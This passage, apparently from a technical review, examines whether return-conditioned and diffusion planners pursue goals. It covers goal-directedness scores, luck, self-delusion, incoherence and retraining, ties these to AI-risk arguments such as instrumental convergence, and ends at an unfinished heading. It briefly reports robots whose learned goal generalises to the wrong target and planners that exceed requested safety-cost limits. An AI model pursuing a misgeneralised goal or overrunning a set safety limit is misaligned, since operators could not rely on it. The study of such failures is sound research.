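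With the prior as baseline, the score still doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function and is still 0 for outcomes the planner can't affect. It no longer has a fixed maximum, because it rises as the chosen behaviour becomes rarer in the recordings. In the earlier maze with three plans, a planner that always took the charger plan would score 6.91 against the prior and 1.10 against a uniform chooser. The prior is therefore a good baseline for detecting selection strong enough to favour unusual means, which the instrumental convergence argument requires.

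The prior is a poor baseline for detecting goals already in the data. If the recorded mice were looking for cheese, a good imitator may have learned to work out where the cheese is, and it would still score 0. Scoring against the uniform baseline detects this pattern but doesn't show whether it came from the recordings or the request. Reporting both scores takes little extra work, since an experimenter can usually obtain the prior by running the planner without a request, for example by using the blank label in Decision Diffuser.

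The utility function also has to include the request. Suppose a planner is asked to get cheese in half of its runs and to avoid cheese in the other half, and always complies. Its mouse gets the cheese half the time, and "get cheese" scores 0, while "do what the request says about cheese" scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make the same general point about systems that take instructions. This planner is very goal-directed, but toward a goal that is given in its input.

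### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score can objectively measure a system. Several of their objections use variations on the cheese example. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse desperately searching for it does no better than one that wanders about. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour.

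In both cases the measure gives 0, if the experimenter models the maze in the obvious way. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so technically all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are right, but this is only a minor problem for the measure. MacDermott and colleagues say their score measures the evidence for a goal, and that a lack of evidence doesn't have to mean a lack of goals. An empty maze provides little evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

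The objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, something yellow, or not to be hungry. An observer can always describe the goal in more detail, and ordinary behaviour won't show which description is right. The score also depends on how the choices are described. Suppose the recordings for the maze with three plans came from a robot that picks every move at random. The robot gets 0 when scored move by move, but 0.76 out of a possible 1.10 for *avoiding* coins when scored on a single choice between the three plans, because its random moves produce the one-coin plan 90% of the time.

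Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This problem matters less for today's generative planners, most of which control a single robot with no rivals.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement a goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognize it. The experiment is weak evidence for that because it has little bearing on methods that read a network's activity while it runs, such as Xu and Rivera's classifiers for language models.

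The best reply is that the score is relative to an observer's choices but not arbitrary. A car's speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and people can still measure it. Once an experimenter has stated the outcomes, the utility function and the baseline, anyone can check that the mouse scores 0.19. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that the measure makes an interpretation explicit, relative to candidate objectives. Rajcic and Søgaard largely allow for this. They say they are open to treating the measures as useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

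This reply works for comparisons that keep the observer's choices fixed. An engineer can raise a planner's guidance strength in steps and see whether its score for coins rises. But saying that Diffuser has a goal-directedness of 12 would make little sense without stating the goal and the baseline.

### Scores on old mazes and behaviour in new ones

Arguments about AI risk predict what a system will do in circumstances nobody has observed, but a goal-directedness score only describes its past behaviour. Shah makes this objection in a comment on jbkjr's post. If "agent" only means that the intentional stance has predicted a system's behaviour so far, it is unclear why the stance should keep working in a situation that could lead to human extinction. Shah says the argument needs further support, such as facts about how the system works internally or what its training tends to produce.

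jbkjr replies that one could require the intentional model to predict behaviour in new situations as well. Such a model would probably have to match what actually causes the behaviour, so the extra facts are still necessary. Shah agreed.

In the training mazes of Hubinger and colleagues' robot, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" get exactly the same score, and the measure can distinguish them only when a door is blue. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. They suggest applying the measure after deliberately changing the environment, similar to Kenton's test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise warns of the weaknesses of behavioural measures,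 and examines the models' internals as well.

The score in new situations also depends on whether the experimenter refits the model. Suppose the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time moves to an unfamiliar maze, where it goes to the cheese only half the time. Fitting β again gives a score of 0, as if the mouse had no particular interest in cheese. Keeping the old model, which still predicts 80%, gives −0.22, because the model now predicts the mouse's choices worse than a coin toss would. The second score is the relevant one for the risk arguments because it tests a prediction made before the mouse entered the new maze.

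## Does asking for an outcome bring it about?

A decision transformer selects actions for their consequences only if requesting a certain return makes it take actions that lead to that return. According to theoretical work, whether a perfectly trained planner would do this depends mostly on how random the environment is and how often the recordings reached the requested return. Trained networks often do worse than the theory predicts, and some hardly respond to the request.

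### Habit times consequences

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) analysed planners that learn to predict an action from a state and the return that followed. Their analysis covers the decision transformer if the recent history counts as part of the state, but not the trajectory transformer, which searches through a learned model.

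Let β(a | s) be the probability that the recorded robot took action a in state s, and let g be the return that followed. With unlimited data, the training loss is lowest when the network gives each action its true frequency among the recordings that passed through s and went on to a return of g. By Bayes' rule, that frequency is

P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

β is how often action a was taken from a given state in the recordings. The fraction is how often the return g followed that action, divided by how often g followed from that state overall. If three-coin runs are twice as common after a step east as they are overall, asking for three coins makes a step east twice as likely as it was in the recordings. So consequences do affect the planner's choices, but only by scaling the recorded frequency of each action.

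### A bad bet

Suppose a robot can take a certain return of 0.9, or gamble and get 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. In the recorded data, the robot chose each option half the time. An operator who wants the highest possible return asks the planner for 1. Given a return of 1, the probability that the robot took the certain option is 0.5 · 0/0.05 = 0, and the probability that it gambled is 0.5 · 0.1/0.05 = 1. The planner therefore gambles every time and averages 0.1. If the operator had asked for 0.9, the planner would have taken the certain option every time.

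Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this example to show that such a planner can be far from maximizing return, even with unlimited data. The example is weaker evidence that the planner fails to pursue the return it was asked for. Anyone who wants a return of exactly 1 should gamble, because the other option can't provide it.

Another of their examples tests that better. A robot has two levers, and each gives a return of either 1 or 0. The good lever gives 1 with probability 0.9, but the robot pulled it in only 10% of the recordings. In the other 90% it pulled the bad lever, which gives 1 with probability 0.1. Among recordings with a return of 1, the two levers are equally common, since 0.1 · 0.9 equals 0.9 · 0.1. A planner asked for 1 therefore pulls each lever half the time and gets 1 in half its runs, although it would get 1 in 90% of them if it always pulled the good lever. Asking for 0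 instead would make it pull the good lever about 1% of the time, and the recordings contain no other returns to ask for.

The request raised the planner's rate of pulling the good lever from 10% to 50%. But a system that chose actions only for their consequences would pull it every time, whatever the recorded robot's habits were.

### Evidence and causes

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes this kind of planner as working out which action it typically takes next "if I assume the desired outcome will happen". The planner picks the action that success would be evidence of, which may not be the action that would cause success.

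Decision theorists draw a similar distinction. *Causal decision theory* ranks actions by what they would bring about, and *evidential decision theory* ranks them by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had taken them. The planner follows neither theory, because it starts from the outcome and estimates how likely each action is given that outcome. Both theories start from an action and consider how likely each outcome is, so an agent following either one would pull the good lever and take the certain 0.9.

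The planner does share a weakness with evidential reasoning. Suppose an operator sent the recorded robot through the left door only on days when the maze held extra coins. In most high-return recordings, the robot then goes left. A planner asked for a high return will go left too, although the choice of door has no effect on the number of coins. A causal reasoner who knew how the recordings were made would ignore this pattern. Recordings of random wandering don't contain it, because the robot's moves then don't depend on anything the planner can't see. But random recordings don't solve the problem with the gamble, and the recorded robot's later moves can also mislead the planner, because they affect the return too.

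### Three conditions for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the planner achieves roughly what the operator asks for under three assumptions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded runs reached the requested return.
- Near-determinism: every action has one normal result, and something else happens with probability at most ε.
- Consistency: after each step, the request falls by exactly the reward received. The decision transformer's loop does this automatically.

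If a run has H steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, then

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

If luck plays no part, ε is zero and so is the shortfall. A planner asked for the best possible return will then achieve it, provided that some recordings reached it. If one move in 10,000 goes wrong and 5% of recordings reached the requested return, a 20-step run falls short by at most 0.88. For the gamble, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so the bound is 2.2, which is useless because the shortfall can't exceed 1. ε and α matter together because the rarer a return is in the recordings, the more likely it is that luck produced it.

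*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to systems that retrain on their own runs, as the online decision transformer does. It proves that behaviour is close to optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In more random environments, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can cause a sudden jump in how often the planner reaches its goal. The proofs cover finite environments and don't account for network errors.

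Return coverage can be hard to get even without luck. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first move leads to either a better place or a worse one. In the better place, a certain move earns 1 each time, but the recorded robot makes it only a tenth of the time. In the worse place, the equivalent move earns 0.5, and the robot makes it half the time. A return of 2 takes two such moves in the better place, with a probability of 0.01, or four in the worse place, with a probability of about 0.06. A planner asked for 2 is therefore about six times as likely to choose the worse place as the better one. It favours the better place only when asked for more than half a point per step, and in a 20-step run at most one recording in ten billion earns that much.

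They found the same problem in a simulation. They trained planners on recordings of a point drifting at random around a plane, where the point earned 1 for each step in a central goal area and lost 1 for each step in a ring around it. A drifting point that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any recordings had a positive return, and the return-conditioned planners never learned to achieve one. These planners did well when the reward rose gradually toward the goal, because they could then learn from ordinary recordings which direction was better.

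The theory gives nearly the same guarantee to a network that just copies the best runs. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two methods on robot-arm and locomotion tasks. Where rewards were sparse, a simple network that copied only the better runs did at least as well as the decision transformer. This agrees with the key-and-door test. Return labels do let one network produce a range of behaviours, which copying the best runs can't do.

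### Why asking can't join two runs together

Suppose some recorded runs start at A. Half of them go to a junction, where the robot always takes the wrong turn and earns nothing. Other runs start at B, go to the same junction, take the correct turn and earn 1. A robot starting at A could also earn 1 by going to the junction and taking the correct turn, but no recorded run follows that whole route. Each run is labelled with what it earned as a whole, and no run from A earned 1, so the recordings don't show what to do at A when the request is 1.

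A method with Bellman backups avoids this problem because it learns from the B runs that the junction has a value of 1, then passes that value back to the move from A to the junction.

A trained network might still succeed by generalizing, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a wall. A simple network that received only the current position and the request did almost as well as the methods with Bellman backups. It followed the usual path in the recordings until it reached a place where some runs had gone to the goal. The decision transformer failed completely because its input includes the history, and every recorded run that began at the starting point had continued past the turn. The simple network also failed when the recordings included runs that went off in a different direction from the start, which shows that its earlier success had depended more on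 the usual path being helpful than on the request. Diffusion planners can join runs in other ways because they generate a whole path at once.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, fix part of the problem by dropping the consistency rule. At each step, they ask for the highest return that any recorded run obtained from the current state. In the junction example, that return is 0 at A, so the robot goes to the junction half the time. At the junction it is 1, and the robot takes the right turn. The success rate rises from zero to 50%. They also prove that a version that looks several steps further ahead can find the best policy the recordings allow, which previously required Bellman backups.

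This fix makes luck more of a problem, though. When the robot chooses between a certain return of 0.9 and a gamble, the highest recorded return is 1, so a program that followed the rule literally would set the requested return to 1 and the robot would always gamble.

### Separating skill from luck

Paster and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained planner can reliably deliver exactly those outcomes that carry no extra information about how the environment responded to the robot's actions. The outcome "the robot took the certain option" qualifies because it depends only on what the robot did. A win in the gamble does not qualify, because it reveals that the lottery paid out.

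Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's return with an average over similar runs. One network sorts the runs into groups, and a second tries to use those groups to predict the environment's next state. The sorting network learns to make the groups useless for that prediction, so that they can't separate lucky runs from unlucky ones. The groups must still help predict the robot's actions, because otherwise the sorting network could succeed by putting every run in one group. ESPER then labels each run with its group's average return and trains a decision transformer on those labels. Winning and losing gambles end up in the same group, labeled with the average return from gambling.

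"You Can't Count on Luck" tests this on a task with three options that appear equally often in the recordings. One option always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A perfectly trained planner asked for 1 takes the certain option two-thirds of the time and the gamble one-third of the time, averaging −0.17. In the experiment, the ordinary decision transformer averaged −0.02 with its best request, while ESPER averaged 1. In the sliding-tile game 2048, where a win meant making a 128 tile, the decision transformer won 57% of games and ESPER won 81%. Increasing the data from 5% to all of the 5 million recorded steps didn't help the decision transformer, but it brought ESPER's performance closer to the requested level.

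The result for 2048 now looks less clear. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary decision transformer on the same recordings, and it scored 0.93, higher than ESPER. Their version always takes the most probable action, which could explain much of the difference, although they also used different code. Always taking the most probable action would also solve the task with three options, because the certain option has a probability of two-thirds. It wouldn't help in the choice between 0.9 and a gamble, where the gamble has a probability of one. It would also pull the wrong lever if the recorded robot had pulled the good one slightly less than 10% of the time. So luck does limit these planners, but how much depends on the recordings and on how the program picks an action from the network's probabilities.

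Most standard benchmarks hardly test any of this because, as Paster and colleagues point out, the usual locomotion tasks and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so.

### How trained networks respond

In a deterministic environment with good recordings, a perfect planner would deliver any return the recordings contain. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how closely trained planners match the return requested. The experimenters used nine sets of recordings from three simulated walking and running robots. For each set, they raised the requested return in steps of 100 points from the benchmark's minimum to its maximum, and ran the robot 30 times at each level. They rescaled the requested and achieved returns so that 100 is an expert's score. The error is the square root of the average squared gap between them, so 0 would mean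 the achieved returns matched the requests exactly.

The decision transformer's average error was 21.4. It did especially badly on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, where it behaved almost identically whatever the request. Its error there was 29.2 on recordings from a controller of middling skill. A planner that ignored the request and always scored 43, about the decision transformer's usual result in that setting, would have an error of about 30 if the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

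On another set of HalfCheetah recordings, the error was 30.9, again about what a planner that ignored the request would get. These recordings came from a controller that was still learning, so they should include much more variety than the first set, which came from a single middling controller and had few examples of very high or very low returns. The lack of such examples therefore probably doesn't explain the error on the first set.

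*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe et al., 2024) offers an explanation based on *attention*, the weights that a transformer gives to different tokens when it makes a prediction. In a decision transformer trained to control a four-legged robot, nearly all the weight in the first layer went to states and very little to returns. The robot collected much more reward than requested at every level tested. Tanaka and colleagues then changed the network so that one part attends only to returns. This reduced the gap between requested and collected reward by 54.9% on locomotion tasks and 34.4% on Atari games, without any estimate of which actions are valuable.

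The same design did less well in the 2026 comparison, where its average error was 18.6, only 13% below the decision transformer's. It had the lowest error of any planner on two sets of recordings for Hopper, a one-legged robot, but its error on the varied HalfCheetah recordings was 50.2, much worse than the decision transformer's. Giving the network better access to the request evidently helps in some tasks, but it doesn't ensure that the network learns how to use it.

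Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in another way. They show that only the latest return-to-go should matter in theory, because the earlier ones merely record rewards the robot has already received. They removed all the returns from the transformer's input and used the latest one to adjust its output just before it predicts an action. On middling recordings, Hopper's score rose from 68.3 to 99.4, while HalfCheetah's rose only from 42.5 to 43.0. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, from the same group, found larger gains for a simulated hand that uses tools and opens doors. These experiments measured the highest score each planner could reach, so they don't show whether it would also score low when given a low target.

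Weak control matters more when the request is a safety limit. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined decision transformers that accept one target for reward and another for safety cost, such as the amount of damage a robot may do. Some trained planners exceeded the requested cost, some were far more cautious than necessary, and some did both at different settings, so an operator can't assume that a planner will stay within the requested limit.

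### Adding a value network

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* also proposes a repair, Q-ALIGN DT. It adds a value network, trained with Bellman backups, that estimates the total future reward following an action. During training, Q-ALIGN DT shifts the requested return up or down by a random amount and compares the planner's actions before and after the shift. The loss includes a penalty only if the higher request produces the action with the lower estimated value, so even a slight difference in the right direction avoids the penalty.

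The value network needs to learn about behaviour that is better than the average in the recordings, so the program trains it on the actions the planner would take if the request were higher by a fixed amount.

The comparison also included QT and QCS, two earlier planners with value networks. Both are trained to choose actions with high estimated value, regardless of what the operator requests.

| Planner | Uses a value network | Average error, nine sets | Error, HalfCheetah (middling) | Error, HalfCheetah (middling and expert) |
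|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | No | 21.4 | 29.2 | 19.8 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | No | 18.6 | 25.2 | 17.6 |
| QT | Yes | 34.2 | 28.1 | 21.2 |
| QCS | Yes | 32.8 | 28.9 | 44.0 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | Yes | 9.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 |

Q-ALIGN DT cuts the decision transformer's error by more than half, and on the mixture of middling and expert recordings it follows requests almost exactly. On middling recordings alone, it still misses the requested outcome by about 12 points. Some of the gain comes from a small layer that combines information from neighbouring time steps. Without it, the average error rises from about 9 to 13, so the value network and its penalty probably account for most of the improvement.

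The experimenters then used requests to make a Q-ALIGN DT that had learned only to run fast run at chosen speeds. They tried 40 requests to find the best ones for the fastest and slowest target speeds, and interpolated for the speeds in between. The average penalty for missing the target speed over 200 steps was 142, compared with 765 for the decision transformer with the same procedure. A planner trained on the speed task itself, and guided by short expert examples, had a penalty of 39. Changing the request can therefore get the robot to do a new task, at least one closely related to the task it learned.

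### Is the repaired planner a reward maximizer?

One could conclude that asking for an outcome works only after someone adds a reward maximizer, and some evidence supports this. Q-ALIGN DT's value network is trained conventionally, and the planner averages 95 when the request is high, compared with 76 for the decision transformer. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* also proves that as the request grows without limit, an ideally trained Q-ALIGN DT takes whichever action has the highest estimated value. People usually ask these planners for more than they can achieve, so in normal use Q-ALIGN DT should behave much like a maximizer.

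QT and QCS show that maximizing reward can interfere with delivering a requested return. Both score higher than the decision transformer on average but follow requests much less closely. On one set of recordings for a two-legged walker, QT's error was 63.7. A planner that always achieved QT's best score there would have an error of about 69, so QT must have ignored most of the low requests. Q-ALIGN DT, by contrast, makes the robot run slowly when the request is low, which a reward maximizer would never do. It ranks actions by estimated value, and the request determines how high in the ranking it chooses.

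This is closer to selecting actions for their consequences than anything in the original decision transformer, although the selection happens during training. At run time the network outputs an action without using the value network or comparing alternatives.

The repair also brings back a risk the original method avoided. Chen and colleagues' decision transformer had no learned score for an optimizer to exploit, whereas Q-ALIGN DT depends on accurate value estimates. Large errors in those estimates can do more harm than small ones, because the penalty grows with the gap between the two actions' estimated values. Two things limit the danger. An inflated estimate misleads the planner only if it changes which of the two actions ranks higher. And the proof about very high requests covers only actions that appear in the recordings, so it gives no reason to expect the planner to discover a useful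 action that no recorded robot took.

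## Do the planner's choices over time serve one goal?

Many goals take several good moves in a row, so a system that pursues one must choose its early moves with later ones in mind. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes two reasons why a planner trained on recordings of someone else's actions may not do this. It may draw false conclusions from its own earlier moves, or it may choose as if someone less able were going to make its later ones. More data or a bigger network won't help, because even a perfect predictor of the recordings can have both problems. They appear when the system stops predicting someone else's actions and starts choosing its own.

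### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

Suppose a stock trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always makes a profit. Recordings of the trader show the trades and the profits, but not what the trader knew. A model trained on these recordings learns to correctly predict that the trader buys half the time, sells half the time, and profits either way.

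Now the model does the trading. It can't predict which way the share will go, so it buys or sells at random and makes a profit half the time. But after buying, it predicts a profit with certainty, because the share always rose after the trader bought. The model is wrongly treating its own purchase as evidence about the share, as if the trader had made it. This mistake is called an *auto-suggestive delusion*. Earlier papers had pointed out the problem, and Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain how it arises in sequence models in *Shaking the foundations*. They argue that a model should learn from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

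Ortega and colleagues also show the delusion's effect over a longer run, using a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates this expert without being told which arm is best. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, it settled on a wrong arm. When they stopped the model from counting its own pulls as evidence, it found the best arm in all three runs.

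The model gets stuck because it treats its own pulls as evidence of which arm is best. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so each pull by the model counts as six-to-one evidence for that arm. Getting no reward is only three-to-one evidence against the arm, so an unrewarded pull still doubles the odds the model gives to that arm over any other. The model returns to the same arm mainly because it pulled that arm before, though to an observer this might look like the steady pursuit of a goal.

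The delusion arises only if the recorded actor knew something that the planner can't observe. Recordings of a person steering a robot might cause it, for example, if the person could see more of the room than the robot's camera captured. According to Ortega and colleagues, the effect is negligible when the planner's observations reveal most of what the actor knew.

Douglas and colleagues built a game to produce the delusion. In the game, a padlock has 15 switches and opens when they all match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five change. The recorded experts know the whole code, so they never need a second try. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the first ten digits but has to guess the rest. Once it has flipped the last few switches, it predicts that the lock will open, as it always did for the experts.

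The experimenters measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true chance of success. It was 1.39, the same as for a model that is certain of something with a 25% chance of happening. They then let the model play, labelled its unsuccessful games as failures, and trained it further on the results. The divergence fell to 0.18, equivalent to certainty about something with an 84% chance. But the model's play hardly improved, with the lock opened in 16.3% of games before the extra training and 17.1% after. A model trained only on random play opened it in 0.05% of games, so the experts' recordings were still very useful.

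### Planning for a weaker successor

A card game illustrates the other problem. In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart gives an even chance of winning, whatever the player chooses afterwards. Starting with a diamond and choosing a heart later always loses. The best strategy is therefore to choose three diamonds.

Suppose the recordings come from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to choose two more and win, while half of those who start with a heart win. Two-thirds of the winning games therefore start with a heart, and a planner asked to win also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Asking it to win has lowered the chance that it starts with a diamond, the right first card, from 1/2 to 1/3.

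That would make some sense if a random player took over after the first card. But the planner makes the later choices itself, and after one diamond it always chooses two more, because every winning game that started with a diamond continued that way. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*. All the planner's choices respond to the same request, but the first relies on a false assumption about the later ones.

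A planner that always took the first card with the higher success rate in the recordings would do worse, because it would start with a heart every time. Generating the whole game at once, as a diffusion planner does, wouldn't help either, because only a third of the winning games start with a diamond.

Comparing complete plans does help. If a program samples 100 games from the random players' distribution and keeps the one with the best predicted result, it will almost certainly find and keep three diamonds. The selection step that Lu and colleagues found so effective in mazes can therefore remove this kind of incoherence without retraining, if the score covers the whole plan. The trajectory transformer's search only partly meets this requirement, because its predicted return-to-go estimates the reward after the search ends as if the robot would then act as it did in the recorded data.

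The incoherence also costs nothing when luck plays no part, since a planner asked to win then chooses only winning sequences.

Instrumental convergence concerns useful means, and these, like the first diamond, often help only if later moves use them. In the coin maze, twenty extra moves are worth less to a robot that wanders than to one that heads for coins, so a planner trained once on wandering will tend to undervalue the charger.

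### Retraining on successes

Suppose the planner plays many games, and its designers retrain it on the games it won. It started with a diamond in a third of its games and won all of them, and it started with a heart in the rest and won half of them. Half of the winning games therefore start with a diamond, so the retrained planner starts with a diamond half the time. In each further round, the planner wins twice as often when it starts with a diamond, so retraining doubles the odds that it starts with one.

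Douglas and colleagues measure a planner's incoherence by how much conditioning its choices on success once more would change them. The last column of the table gives this change for the first card, as a KL divergence.

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Success rate | Incoherence at the first card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players in the recordings | 1/2 | 3/8 | 0.057 |
| Planner asked to win | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.059 |
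| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.057 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.044 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.028 |

After eight rounds, the planner starts with a diamond more than 99% of the time.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this works well beyond card games. Let π be the current policy and R = 1 mean success. One round of retraining replaces π with

G(π)(a | s) = p_π(a | s, R = 1)

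which is the probability that π took action a in state s, given that the run succeeded. The theorem says that repeating G leads to an optimal policy under these assumptions:

- The numbers of states, actions and time steps are finite.
- The first policy gives every action some probability in every state.
- Each run ends in a single success or failure, with a probability that depends only on the final state and action.

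The proof starts from the last move. After k rounds, the probability of a last move is

π_k(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · p(R = 1 | s, a)^k

because each round multiplies it by the move's chance of success. If one move succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, the odds in favour of the better one grow by half each round, and by a factor of more than 3,000 in 20 rounds. Once the last moves are good, the same argument applies to the move before, and so on back to the first.

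This formula is also exponential weighting, with the logarithm of the chance of success as the utility and the number of rounds as β. Each round of retraining therefore strengthens the optimization, even if the operator never changes the request.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly. A move that the first policy makes once in a million runs meets the theorem's requirement of nonzero probability, but a real batch of runs probably won't contain it.

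Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on tic-tac-toe with a small decision transformer. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning against an opponent that moved at random, and recorded 10,000 games in which it moved first. They then trained it further on these games and repeated the process. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score after two rounds rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when moving first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when moving second, although it always moved first in the new games. A perfect player never loses and beats a random opponent nearly every time, so the planner was still far from optimal.

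When it moved first, its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The experiment therefore supports the claim that retraining improves play, but doesn't yet show that it makes a real network more coherent. It isn't strong evidence against that claim either, because the theorem only guarantees that incoherence disappears in the limit, and in the card game the figure for the first card also rises slightly before it falls.

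### When one planner serves many goals

The theorem is about a planner that has one goal and learns only from its successes. The online decision transformer also learns from runs that missed their target, after a program relabels each one with the return it actually achieved. This uses all the data, but it mixes runs that the planner made in response to different requests.

Suppose a machine produces either a red ball or a blue one. The left lever gives red 70% of the time, and the right lever gives blue 70% of the time. A planner that always pulls the better lever for the requested colour succeeds in 70% of its runs. Its operator asks for each colour equally often, then relabels every run with the colour that came out and retrains the planner. Of the runs now labelled "red", 30% used the right lever, because the operator had asked for blue but the machine produced red. The retrained planner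 copies this mix, so when asked for red it pulls the left lever only 70% of the time, and its success rate falls to 58%. If the operator had kept only the runs that produced the requested colour, the success rate would have stayed at 70%.

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that relabelling and retraining amounts to averaging the policies for all the goals, then giving more weight to actions that lead to the requested one. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging can do more harm than the reweighting repairs. In the paper's example with a continuous range of actions, one round lowers the reward by about 13%. The paper also proves that in some environments the planner gets worse with every round. The danger is greatest when different goals call for different actions in the same situations.

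This helps explain why Štrupl and colleagues found that retraining can be unstable when outcomes involve chance, while Douglas and colleagues proved that it converges. The instability result concerns systems that relabel their runs. Štrupl and colleagues also show that a system that keeps only the runs that met their request is equivalent to an older method, reward-weighted regression, which converges to an optimal policy even when outcomes involve chance. Such a system learns more slowly because it throws away most of its data.

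Retraining reliably makes a planner coherent about one goal, but with many goals, the result depends on how the designers handle failed runs.

### Planners that learn from their own runs

Several current planners learn from their own runs, and most of their designers have moved away from plain relabelling. Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, report that the online decision transformer fails when its original recordings are of medium or low quality. It learns which actions go with a requested return, but to improve it needs to know how changing its actions would change the return. Luo and Zhu replace relabelling with reinforcement learning. They reset the simulator to the same state several times, let the planner continue from there, and train it to make the higher-reward continuations more likely. The resulting planner outperformed the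 earlier online methods, but it is no longer just a model of recorded behaviour.

Other designers train the planner only on its successful attempts. *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model that generates a video of a task, and a second network that turns the video into robot movements. For each of 12 simulated tasks absent from its training data, the system made 30 attempts per round and learned from the successful ones. Its average success rate rose from 14.7% to 44.2% in four rounds. A policy that predicted actions directly rose from 5.6% to 23.2% with the same procedure. When a vision-language model, rather than the simulator, judged success, the planner still improved, from 17.0% to 38.4%. Each loop concerns a single task and each attempt either succeeds or fails, so this setup is close to the setting of Douglas and colleagues'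 theorem.

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a planner learns to plan for its own later moves. Its diffusion model generates a series of images as subgoals, and a controller moves a robot arm from one to the next. The original recordings come from people steering the robot by hand, so a planner trained on them may choose subgoals that a person could reach but its controller can't. This is the reverse of the card-game problem, because the planner chooses as if someone more skilful were going to carry out its plan.

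Grislain and colleagues retrained both networks on successful runs. On a benchmark that gives the robot five instructions in a row, the average number completed rose from 2.69 to 4.28 in three rounds, and the share of runs that completed all five rose from 29.2% to 71.3%. To separate better coordination from the effect of having more data, they also trained new versions on successful runs alone, using the same number of runs as in the original recordings:

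| Planner learned from | Controller learned from | Instructions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | Human recordings | 2.69 |
| Its own successes | Human recordings | 2.45 |
| Human recordings | Its own successes | 2.86 |
| Its own successes | Its own successes | 2.89 |

The retrained planner chose subgoals that the original controller could get closer to, but together they completed fewer instructions. Grislain and colleagues think the subgoal images leave out details such as how to grip an object, so reaching a subgoal doesn't guarantee task success. Retraining both networks gave a gain of 0.20 instructions, far less than the full procedure, so most of the improvement to 4.28 needed further rounds and a growing store of data. Retraining also stalled on tasks where the robot almost never succeeded at first, as one would expect when a useful move is too rare to appear in a batch.

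Similar methods now control physical robots. The model *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) generates movements by a process related to diffusion. Its input includes a label for whether an action was better than expected, according to a value network. Amin and colleagues retrain it on demonstrations, human corrections and its own runs, including failed ones. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used the method as a baseline in a study of 96 robots.

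The value network predicts what will happen if the policies that produced its data continue from the current state. The data comes from people at first, and later from a mixture of people and earlier versions of the robot's own policy. The labels therefore always lag somewhat behind the policy that will make the later moves, though each round reduces the gap.

### A comparison with language models

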